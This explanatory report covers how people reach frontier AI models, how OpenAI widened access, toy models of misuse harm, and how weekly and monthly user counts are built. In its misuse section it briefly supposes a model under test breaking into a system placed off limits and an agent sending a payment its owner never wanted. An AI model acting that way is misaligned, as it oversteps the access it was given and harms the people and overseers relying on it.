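# Access Channels for Frontier AI Models: User Growth, Misuse and Monitoring

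## How people reach a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A person or program sends it text, images or sound, and it returns an answer. The model is a very large set of numbers, its trained parameters, and running it requires specialised computers in a data centre. Most users have no copy of the model and instead send requests over a network to machines that the developer or one of its partners controls. The route a request takes is called an access channel. The five most important channels are a consumer app, an application programming interface (API), a cloud platform, another company's product, and a spoken conversation.

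A developer can also publish a model's parameters, so that anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's involvement. Such a model is called open-weight, and its developer cannot withdraw it later. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* calls the alternative structured access, in which people use a model on conditions that the developer sets and can enforce. All five channels can provide structured access, but they differ in how much the developer learns about the user.

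OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is involved in all five routes and has publicly announced most changes to its terms, which makes its record the easiest to follow. Anthropic, Google and other developers offer broadly similar routes under their own terms.

### One request by five routes

The simplest way for a tenant to get a plain-language summary of a ten-page rental contract is to open ChatGPT in a browser, paste in the contract and ask. This takes no skill beyond typing and, in many countries, no account. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, a visitor who has not logged in can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot save it. OpenAI does not offer logged-out use in Europe outside the United Kingdom.

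A tenant who wants to keep the conversation opens her own account. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that new ChatGPT accounts no longer need a phone check. In some countries she can sign up with a phone number instead of an email address, although OpenAI's *Phone only signups* says that a paid plan still requires a verified email. She can use the account for free or pay for a monthly subscription. In late 2026, the Plus plan cost $20 a month and the largest Pro plan cost $500, while the Go plan cost less than Plus.

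The model a ChatGPT user gets depends on their plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 assign GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go users and GPT-6 Sol to subscribers on the higher plans, while the Pro reasoning option runs on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. The app has an enormous number of users, but not all of them have access to the strongest model.

Suppose a letting agency has 8,000 contracts to summarise, too many to paste in one by one. A programmer writes a short script that sends each contract to the model through the API, a connection that lets software make requests. The agency holds the account and pays according to how much text the model processes. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. According to OpenAI, a new user of its API must verify a phone number by text message or, in some countries, WhatsApp to create a first key.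 Later keys need no further verification. Users usually then add a payment card.

The API lets users automate requests and send them in large volumes. On the page for its *DevDay 2025* conference, OpenAI (2025) put traffic on its API platform at 6 billion tokens a minute, or more than 8 trillion a day at that rate (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Using the API now takes less skill than it did, because someone who cannot program can ask an AI agent to write the script. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists Codex, an agent that writes and reviews software, as part of every ChatGPT plan, including the free one.

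A larger property company might take the third route, through a cloud platform such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services, where it already rents storage and computing. These platforms also resell AI models. The company's technical staff switch the model on in its existing account, and the charge appears on its usual bill. A small new customer typically needs a cloud account and a payment card, while a large one negotiates a contract. The programming is much the same as for a direct API call, but the cloud company collects the payment and holds the customer's details. The developer gains access to organisations that would be slow to approve a new supplier.

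OpenAI took an early step in this direction in September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3, its language model of that year, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020, *OpenAI licenses GPT‑3 technology to Microsoft*). OpenAI continued to offer the model through its own API. The licence put a second company between OpenAI and some of the model's users, though it fell short of resale.

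Our tenant may use an AI model without seeking one out. The website where she found the flat could have a button that explains contracts by sending her document to a model. This feature is a downstream product, meaning an app or service that another company builds on a developer's API. The website holds the API account and pays the developer. She gives the website whatever information it asks of visitors, perhaps none, and she may not know which model wrote the explanation. The developer receives requests from thousands of people under the website's API key.

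Downstream products give people access to models in software they already use. Apple's assistant Siri can pass questions to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* says iPhone owners can turn this on with or without a ChatGPT account. Companies can also offer their customers a model as an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Presence* describes agents that resolve billing problems or support insurance claims; the company that deploys an agent decides what it may do and when a person must take over.

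A model's developer can sometimes identify the end user of a downstream product. In September 2026 OpenAI began letting people sign in to other companies' products with a ChatGPT account. In a limited preview, Plus and Pro subscribers can also let participating apps use their ChatGPT allowance. The user then pays for the model through her own subscription, though the app may charge separately for its service. OpenAI can tell whose allowance the app is using.

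The last route is a voice interface, which lets a person use a model by speaking and listening, whereas dictation only turns speech into typed text. The tenant might ask about her notice period while driving. In the ChatGPT app, she uses the same account and subscription as for typing. Since September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode has also worked with connected apps, and users with access to ChatGPT Work, the product's section for longer tasks, can ask aloud for a document or a spreadsheet.

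Callers in the United States and Canada can also reach the model by telephone, with no account and 30 free minutes a month, according to OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*. This lets people use the model if they have no smartphone or find typing hard. People can also speak to a model through a downstream product. OpenAI runs its own telephone support on Presence and doesn't require callers to have a ChatGPT account. Any company that builds a similar line lets its callers speak to a model they did not choose.

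### How access widened

OpenAI opened its first commercial channel, the GPT-3 API, as a private beta on 11 June 2020. In *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) said it would admit only approved customers and approved uses. It also reviewed every product before it could go live. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the product was, how the customer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The company worried most about products that let anybody generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It preferred designs that kept a person in the loop, restricted who could use them, or held the model to one topic and a limited length. By September 2020 it had received tens of thousands of applications.

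OpenAI removed the waiting list for its GPT-3 API on 18 November 2021. Developers in supported countries could then sign up with just an email address and start at once, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), a Voicebot news report. In *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*, OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards: models that followed instructions more closely, a free content filter for developers, and monitoring for misuse. The company no longer checked developers before they could experiment, but it still reviewed finished applications before they went live.

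ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, according to the date of a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022). OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview to gather users' feedback. Much of the change was in how people used the model. GPT-3 users steered it by showing it a few examples of the text they wanted it to continue. ChatGPT answered questions and follow-up questions in ordinary language, so skill at writing such prompts mattered far less. The Decoder reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a comparable chatbot, Sparrow, but had decided for security reasons not to release it.

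OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* then offered outside developers the model behind ChatGPT and a speech-to-text system for use in their own products, after OpenAI had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 per cent. Price also limits access, and a fall that large lets developers build products they could not have afforded before.

OpenAI made accounts optional for ChatGPT on 1 April 2024. Until then, new users had to give an email address and a phone number, or sign in through Google, Microsoft or Apple, according to Tom's Guide's *You can use ChatGPT without an account* (2024). People without an account could use the older GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 and voice conversation still required one. OpenAI knew less about these users, and its *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) announced extra safeguards for them that blocked prompts and answers in a wider range of categories.

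OpenAI next relaxed its limits on how much people on the Free and Go plans could use ChatGPT. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), posted on 6 August, promised them unlimited text chats from the following week, subject to what it called abuse guardrails. Caps remained on file uploads, images and other tools. The free model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) identified as the smallest of its family, so free users could chat far more, but not with the family's most capable model.

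While each of these steps made it easier to ask a model for something, personal agents reduce how often a person has to ask. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presented an early system that used its own virtual computer to work on websites and requested permission before any consequential action. The company has since withdrawn it in favour of ChatGPT Work. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and keep working towards a goal between conversations. Dots were first available to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, though Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait. A month later, Pro users in the United States began to get the option of texting their dot.

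By December 2026 OpenAI had begun to extend Dots to the $20 Plus plan and to those European countries, but it had no date for free accounts, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), a dot can use more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, log in to websites with its owner's saved passwords and, for Plus subscribers in the United States, use a wallet to make purchases that the user authorises. A consumer subscription now includes some of the automation that once required an API key and a programmer. The request about the rental contract could become a standing instruction to watch the landlord's emails and draft replies.

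Access has also narrowed in places. OpenAI closed its WhatsApp channel on 15 January 2026, and it grants some specialised models, such as GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences, only to applicants it has approved. The company's announcements are good evidence of what it offered and when, but much weaker evidence that the accompanying safeguards worked, because the posts of 2021, April 2024 and August 2026 do not report how often those safeguards failed.

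### Misuse and unauthorised acts by models

Misuse here means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm or break the law, as when a fraudster has a model write deceptive letters. It does not include unintended harm, such as a tenant losing her deposit because she relied on a model's mistaken summary.

Developers' rules also prohibit uses that are not misuse, so a count of rule violations is not a count of misuse. In 2020 OpenAI said it would cut off uses found to cause harm to people as well as those intended to, including harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also reserved the right to cut off downstream products whose safeguards against misuse by their own users were too weak. Its content rules of November 2021 also banned adult material and political campaigning, much of which is legal and harms nobody. OpenAI explained that it banned adult content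 because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable use.

A model can also cause harm by doing something that no person asked for. Suppose a developer is testing a new model on its own computers, and the model breaks into a system that the testers had placed off limits. No customer, account or access channel is involved, so closing the app to anonymous visitors or checking customers' identities would not have prevented any harm. Prevention depends on how the developer trains the model and how it isolates and monitors its tests.

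Personal agents make misuse harder to distinguish from actions the owner never wanted. If a dot's owner tells it to defraud somebody, that is misuse, even though software carries out every step. If the dot sends a payment its owner never wanted, the act came through an access channel, but nobody misused the model. The two payments could look identical from the outside, and telling them apart requires knowing something about the person behind the account and what they asked for. Which company can know this depends on the channel.

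| Channel | What a newcomer must supply | Typical user | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, logged out | Nothing, where the developer offers it | A casual or first-time visitor | Nobody by name; the developer sees a browser session |
| Consumer app, with an account | An email address, or in some countries a phone number; payment for a higher plan | An individual at home or at work | The developer, as far as the account details are true |
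| Direct API | An account, a verified phone number for the first key, usually a card | A programmer or a software company | The developer knows the account holder, but not necessarily whoever uses the resulting software |
| Cloud platform | A cloud account with a card or a contract | An organisation that already rents computing | The cloud company knows the customer; the customer knows its own staff and users |
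| Downstream product | Whatever the product asks for, sometimes nothing | A customer of another company | The company that runs the product; the developer too, if the user signs in with the developer's account |
| Voice in the developer's app | Usually the same account as for typing | Someone whose hands or eyes are busy | The developer |
| Telephone call | A phone, and for 1-800-ChatGPT a US or Canadian number | A caller without the app, or a company's customer | Often nobody by name; whoever runs the line may see a phone number |

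## Arguments about access, misuse and oversight

OpenAI could close its WhatsApp channel in January 2026 because none of the channel's users had a copy of the model. Arguments about access and misuse mostly concern how useful that kind of control is once a model has hundreds of millions of users.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) says the approach aims to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm. It also aims to prevent users from modifying or reproducing the model, because someone with their own version can remove the developer's restrictions.

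Developers can control how a model is used by changing the model itself or by restricting who can access it. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, but this would leave the model without medical knowledge for all users. It could instead vet its customers and turn away those who plan to offer diagnoses. Laboratories that print DNA to order face a similar problem and need to screen orders in case a customer wants material for a weapon.

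Shevlane distinguishes between a model as information and a model as a tool. Anyone who has the file of parameters can copy it, share it and retrain it. Someone who can only send requests can use the model without having the file, which Shevlane compares to holding a keycard for certain rooms of a building. Developers have tried to control use by publishing only part of the information, with poor results. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and gained full use of the model.

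An API serves both aims because every request passes through the developer's computers and the parameters never leave them. The developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or offer some capabilities only to some customers. It can also change its rules when a new kind of abuse appears. A cap on requests, for example, both slows down automated abuse and makes it harder to collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy. The developer can also let customers adapt the model, as long as it does the retraining on its own machines and approves the changes.

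Shevlane also presents structured access as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, nobody can reverse them. A developer that learns of serious harm can withdraw the model or narrow what it does, but harm is harder to detect in a downstream product. Shevlane thought OpenAI's early preference for single-topic products helped with this, because the API provider could notice if a mathematics chatbot started receiving prompts about other subjects. That helps less now that the most popular product is an open-ended chatbot.

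Critics can object that this concentrates power in a few companies with a commercial interest in selling access. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy would not give everyone power over the rules, since each person could use the model but would have no say over how others use it. That point is sound but limited. Shevlane also replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, but somebody would still have to create that arrangement, and OpenAI decides for itself whom to approve for a model such as GPT-Rosalind.

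### Release and practical access

A developer can release a model that few people are able to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes release, meaning whether a developer makes a model available, from access, meaning whether people can use it in practice. Its example of an openly downloadable model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Running it locally took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's parameters, but it offered the model through an app and an API and paid for the hosting, which made GPT-4 more accessible to most people than Llama.

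Solaiman and colleagues divide access into resourcing (the hardware and money a person needs), technical usability (the skill it takes) and utility (whether the model is useful to that person, for instance in their language). Of the changes described earlier, free unlimited chat lowered the cost, and ChatGPT's question-and-answer format reduced the skill needed. Neither required OpenAI to release anything new about how its models work.

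Each improvement in access also helps people with bad intentions. A good interface helps someone who knows nothing about computers write a cover letter, honest or fraudulent. Support for more languages can bring in attackers from regions where the developer has few staff able to monitor them. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that wider access brings more beneficiaries and more potential abusers, and also changes how well the developer can recognise misuse, intervene and bear the cost of doing so.

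The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had earlier set out a ladder of access. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, describes seven levels:

| Level | What people outside the company get |
|---|---|
| 0: fully closed | Nothing |
| 1: paper publication | A technical description of the model |
| 2: query API | Answers to requests, with the model on the developer's servers |
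| 3: modular API | Answers, and some insight into the model's components or training |
| 4: gated download | A copy of some components, subject to conditions on who may have them |
| 5: non-gated download | A copy without that gate |
| 6: fully open | Every component |

Brammer finds that the risk of malicious use rises with the level of access. Brammer based this finding on interviews, a survey and a working group's discussions, and relied on the group's judgement where no data existed. The finding is informed opinion about the direction of the effect, and Brammer does not estimate its size.

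The ladder is also too coarse to compare access channels. A logged-out chat, a paid subscription, an API key and a telephone call all belong at or near level 2, because the user gets answers but the company keeps the model. These channels differ in how many people they reach, how much each person can automate and what the developer knows about its users. Brammer and Shevlane also use "structured access" differently. Brammer applies the term to the gradual release of a model and gives GPT-2 as an example, while Shevlane excludes GPT-2 because people who downloaded it could modify it freely.

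### A simple model of expected harm

To compare channels within a level, it helps to split the expected number of harms in a year into five factors:

H = N × q × a × u × r

Here N is the number of users, q is the share of them who intend harm, and a is the number of attempts each of those people makes a year. The amount that access adds to each attempt's chance of success is u, and r is the share of attempts that the developer fails to stop. If a fraud would succeed three times in a thousand without the model and four times with it, u is one in a thousand. Researchers call this increase uplift and can try to measure it in experiments.

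The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a free app gains 200 million users, and one in a million, or 200 people, intends harm. Suppose also that a developer opens 10,000 API accounts, and one account holder in a thousand, or 10 people, intends harm. The 200 app users type their requests by hand and make 10 attempts each, while the 10 API users write scripts and make 5,000 each. In both groups, access adds one in a thousand to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the developer stops half of the attempts.

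The app then produces 200 × 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1 expected harm a year, and the API produces 10 × 5,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 25. Ten people with scripts outweigh 200 people without them. Several changes to the assumptions reverse that ranking:

| Invented assumption, changed one at a time | App: harms a year | API: harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 25 |
| Each person can make only one attempt a year | 0.1 | 0.005 |
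| The developer stops 99 per cent of API attempts | 1 | 0.5 |
| One app user in 20,000 intends harm | 50 | 25 |
| Access adds only one chance in 50,000 to each automated attempt | 1 | 0.5 |
| App users can automate too, with 5,000 attempts each | 500 | 25 |

The single-attempt case fits crimes that need weeks of work or physical materials, where a script does not help much. The 99 per cent case would apply if thousands of similar requests from one account made an abuser easy to spot. Recent products make the last row more plausible, since a $20 ChatGPT subscription now includes an agent that keeps working while the user is away.

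The starting case also shows why a developer might check API customers more closely than app users, even if it worried about both. At a dollar per account, checks would cost $10,000 for the API and $200 million for the app, yet the API checks would address 25 times as much expected harm. The formula does not account for severity, however. It needs a sixth factor, the damage each success does, because one attack on a hospital network may matter more than a thousand petty frauds.

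Published models use similar parts. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define the risk an AI assistant adds as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. They calculate the risk in each situation as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is now the total number of attempts a year, D the damage per success, f(t) the distribution of time that people will spend on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Safeguards work in this model by costing time. A person who must struggle for each answer reaches the same chance of success later, and many will have given up by then. This is more realistic than treating every attempt as either stopped or not. Clymer and colleagues still call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they admit that some of its assumptions are false.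 One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, which is awkward for a study of wider access, because wider access may well change that number.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They assumed that attackers had full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so the model leaves out safeguards. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these factors for one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized business. Language models playing the part of experts estimated them for the other scenarios.

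In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above a baseline without useful AI. No single factor dominated, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. This counts against the 5,000 attempts in the invented example, at least for crimes where each attempt exposes the attacker. But it is weak evidence, because in the one scenario where both humans and simulated experts gave estimates, some of the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower.

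The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. This kind of theory identifies which quantities need to be measured and how they combine, but it does not supply their values, and its ranking of two channels depends on those values.

### Does harm grow in proportion to users?

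If the other four factors stay the same, doubling the number of users doubles expected harm, but those factors may change. People who join because a service has become free may differ from those who sat on OpenAI's waiting list in 2020. That difference could raise or lower expected harm, and the number of users is not enough to tell which. A criminal group may need only one account, so its fifth would add little harm, and several fraudsters may pursue the same victims. Either would make harm grow more slowly than the number of users.

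It could also grow faster. Clymer and colleagues point out that a bigger pool of users includes more people who look for weaknesses in the safeguards, often with no wish to hurt anyone. If they share what they find, a novice who does mean harm can use it, and r goes up for every attempt, including those by people who already had accounts. In their simulation, which uses example values, the safeguards fail suddenly and the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit. On those values, a developer that noticed promptly would have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. It would not have that time if the type of harm took days instead of months.

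For small, separate harms such as individual frauds, a reasonable first estimate is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, provided that the new users resemble the old ones. For a rare catastrophe, people care more about whether it happens at all. Suppose 200 people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 2,000 such people it is about 86 per cent, so ten times as many people raise the chance less than fivefold. The expected number of catastrophes does rise tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, so how much the risk grows depends on whether one measures the number of catastrophes or the chance of at least one.

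### Did determined actors already have access?

Another argument is that anyone set on causing harm got access to a capable model years ago, so the next hundred million users hardly matter. This is surely right in part, because a well-funded criminal group could already open an API account in 2021, and logged-out chat gives it little more than some anonymity. Brammer, discussing published research, uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the possibility that people could have obtained the same knowledge by other legitimate means. The more likely that is, the smaller u becomes.

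Brammer's account also suggests a flaw in the argument, because the people who gain most from published knowledge are in a "Goldilocks zone" where they can apply it but could not discover it themselves. By the same reasoning, wider access matters most for people with moderate skill and little determination, who would not have joined a waiting list or learned to program. When access takes less effort, some of them may try things they would not have tried before, so q and a can rise even if the most dangerous groups gain nothing.

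Attackers' capacity matters as well as their skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) starts from the finding that the world's software has more weaknesses than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, an experienced attacker who already has a model can still do more damage with a larger usage allowance or a better agent.

The estimates by Murray and colleagues give the "already had access" argument some support at the extremes. At October 2025 capabilities, estimated risk increased most for phishing by amateurs and decreased for espionage by the most capable state agencies. However, there was no steady pattern between those extremes, and the decrease came partly from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. The argument also applies only to a fixed set of capabilities, and existing users gain new ones whenever a developer gives their accounts access to a stronger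 model.

### Does wide access help defenders?

Software engineers can repair a program with the same skills that attackers use to break into it. In tests for a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted across 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The benefits can spread well beyond the people who use the model. If the volunteers who maintain a popular piece of free software find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, they protect every product that installs the new version. In the formula, defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and good preparation also reduces the damage from attacks that do succeed.

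Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources each side needs to win. Attackers have a structural advantage because they need only one serious flaw, whereas defenders must find and fix them all. The gap between 77 and 61 per cent shows that finding a flaw does not ensure it gets fixed. Defenders also have to be careful in ways that attackers do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standard methods for assuring the quality of AI tools, so organisations that depend on reliability find them hard to adopt.

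Wide access can even make defenders' work harder. Many software projects pay or thank outsiders who report flaws. Anyone with a language model can now produce a convincing but false report in seconds, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes experts spending hours or days reviewing such reports. The people who send them may well believe they are helping. The formula leaves them out because they intend no harm, but reviewing their reports takes time that defenders could spend on real flaws.

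The most convincing reply in favour of wide access is that, without it, some defenders are left out. Large technology companies can buy the best tools and employ people to run them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and old computer systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the point to countries whose defenders cannot get a frontier model because of its price or another government's export decision, while their adversaries can. Cheap and open access would remove some of these barriers, but trailing-edge organisations would often still lack the staff to install fixes.

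A developer could instead give its strongest security tools only to defenders it has checked. The case for wide access then depends on how many defenders this would leave out. The maintainers of important software are fairly easy to identify and invite, but a small hospital with ageing computers and no security specialist may never apply.

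## Counting users

The formula for expected harm begins with N, the number of users, which developers cannot observe directly. They log accounts, browsers and requests, then decide which of these to treat as a user, how recently a user must have done something to count as active, and which products to include. They make these choices differently and seldom explain them alongside the headline figure.

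### From accounts to people

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, gives the most detailed public account of how OpenAI counts users. The study counts logged-in users by distinct login credentials, meaning email addresses, and logged-out users by distinct browser cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Weekly active users are the credentials and cookies that appear at least once in seven days.

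Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT about her rental contract on her laptop without logging in. Two days later she logs in on her phone, then clears the laptop's cookies and asks again there without logging in. She now counts as three weekly users. The count can also be too low, because a couple who share one login count as one user. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count to exceed the number of distinct people "somewhat", but they do not estimate by how much.

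By this method, ChatGPT had more than 100 million logged-in weekly users a year after its launch in November 2022 and almost 350 million after two years. By the end of July 2025 it had more than 700 million weekly users, but this figure includes people who used it without logging in, which OpenAI had allowed since April 2024. Part of the rise may therefore come from the wider count, though probably only a small part, because logged-out users were a minority.

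Chatterji and colleagues compare the 700 million accounts to nearly 10 per cent of the world's adults. But accounts are not the same as people, and some may belong to teenagers, because the study lists no age limit for its growth data. "About one adult in ten" is therefore a fair description of the scale rather than a measured share.

The growth data cover the Free, Plus and Pro plans but exclude the Business, Enterprise and Education plans and the API. The 700 million figure therefore does not count an employee who uses only her employer's Enterprise workspace during the week.

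Chatterji and colleagues also sampled messages to study what people use ChatGPT for, and they excluded more from these samples than from the user count. They dropped users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that were deactivated or banned. Their main sample also omits logged-out visitors. These exclusions do not affect the user count, but they make the samples a poor guide to misuse, because they remove users OpenAI had already caught and, in the main sample, the logged-out visitors it knew least about.

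OpenAI has since turned this work into a regular publication, OpenAI Signals. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers version 3.0 of the data for anyone to reuse with attribution. The main dataset covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and OpenAI publishes data on its enterprise customers separately. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says that leaving out Codex and the enterprise and education products understates total use at work and in education.

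In Signals, a user is active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The count excludes under-18s and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. The definition also excludes someone who opens the app only to reread an old answer. Read literally, it excludes someone whose dot monitors her landlord's emails all week while she sends it no messages. As agents do more work between conversations, a count of people who sent messages will capture less of what the models are doing.

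The choice of week can matter too. January's figure depends on the last week of December, when schools and many offices are closed.

Signals shows regional growth relative to July 2023 instead of giving totals. Africa and Asia have grown fastest by this measure, which favours regions that started with few users. For example, growth from 1 million users to 10 million is tenfold, while growth from 50 million to 200 million is only fourfold but adds far more people. OpenAI also found that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, which gives some weight to Solaiman and colleagues' concern about languages in which a developer has few staff able to monitor abuse.

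### ChatGPT's latest figures

At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The paying total combines consumer subscriptions with paid business seats, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's story on the briefing. OpenAI did not say how many of each there were (Sostav, *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, 2026).

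In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, over 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land, a trade publication. Because December's 100 million includes both groups, the comparable February figure is about 59 million, and the increase is about 70 per cent. Counting only consumer subscribers in February would make it look as if the number of payers had doubled.

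The December figures give about one payer for every twelve weekly users. The ratio is approximate because a subscriber can go a week without using the service, and the weekly count may not include everyone with a business seat. Still, about 1.1 billion weekly users do not pay, so OpenAI has no current payment card to help identify them.

It is not entirely clear which products the 1.2 billion figure covers. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could mean everyone who uses any OpenAI product. Press reports, including *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, took it to mean ChatGPT users. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer ChatGPT product, later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in an interview published as *OpenAI* that ChatGPT itself had grown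 from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. The December briefing also used the figure for ChatGPT.

The evidence therefore suggests that the total covers ChatGPT alone, but ChatGPT has grown to include ChatGPT Work, Codex and Dots. The reports of the briefing do not say whether the total includes people who use only Codex, or whether it includes business plans, which Chatterji and colleagues left out.

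The dates imply a rise in weekly users that is rapid but possible. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported on 30 July, from internal company data, that ChatGPT had just under a billion weekly users. OpenAI lifted the limit on free text chats in August, which may have attracted new users or led existing ones to return more often. If ChatGPT had kept growing after September at the rate Fry described, 100 million users a month, it would have had about 1.4 billion by December, but OpenAI still said "more than 1.2 billion". Growth may have slowed, or the company may have repeated an old figure.

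Fry also told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT has 250 million weekly voice users, "combined" for dictation and for speaking with ChatGPT. People who dictate are still sending written messages, which they can edit first, as TechRadar's *I talked to ChatGPT all day instead of typing* notes. Without a breakdown, the number of people who hold spoken conversations could be anywhere below 250 million. "Combined" may also mean that OpenAI added two separate counts. In that case, anyone who both dictates and converses is counted twice, and there could be as few as 125 million distinct users.

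### Weekly and monthly counts

Google said in August 2026 that a billion people a month used its Gemini app, and Meta said in autumn 2025 that more than a billion a month used its assistant, Meta AI, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24. Perplexity, an AI search company, told the *Financial Times* in April 2026 that it had more than 100 million monthly users, including users of its search tools and agents. TVN24 warns that none of these figures is directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure.

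Anthropic's best-known figure is for customers, not weekly or monthly users. The company disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, and Mediasat notes that it did not separate consumers from businesses. The analysis firm Sacra describes these customers by the revenue they brought in over twelve months. The count presumably excludes people who use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for free, and may include an organisation with thousands of staff as one customer.

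| Service | Reported figure | Period | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 1.2 billion users | Week | December 2026 | Mediasat |
| ChatGPT, paying | More than 100 million, consumer and business | None given | December 2026 | Mediasat |
| ChatGPT, voice and dictation | 250 million users | Week | Autumn 2026 | Kantrowitz |
| Gemini app | 1 billion users | Month | August 2026 | TVN24 |
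| Meta AI | More than 1 billion users | Month | Autumn 2025 | TVN24 |
| Perplexity | More than 100 million users | Month | April 2026 | TVN24 |
| Claude | About 40 million customers | Twelve months of revenue | September 2026 | Sacra |

A monthly count is larger because it gives occasional users more time to appear. Someone who uses a chatbot every Monday counts in every week and in the month. Someone who uses it once, on the 10th, counts in the month but in only one of its weeks. In a 28-day month, every monthly user is active in at least one week and at most four. If a service has M monthly users, its average weekly count W must therefore satisfy

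M/4 ≤ W ≤ M

Google's figure of 1 billion monthly users for Gemini could mean anything from 250 million to 1 billion weekly users. A reader could not tell from the published numbers whether a service with 600 million weekly users is larger or smaller than Gemini.

ChatGPT's monthly user count cannot be lower than its weekly count if both are counted the same way, so it had at least 1.2 billion monthly users in December. That is more than Google had claimed for Gemini in August, but the size of the gap cannot be worked out from these figures, and Gemini had more than three months to grow in between.

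Monthly and weekly user counts are easy to mix up. ChatGPT, for example, reached "100 million users" by both measures in 2023. The bank UBS estimated about 100 million monthly users in January, and OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November, according to the timeline in IT之家.

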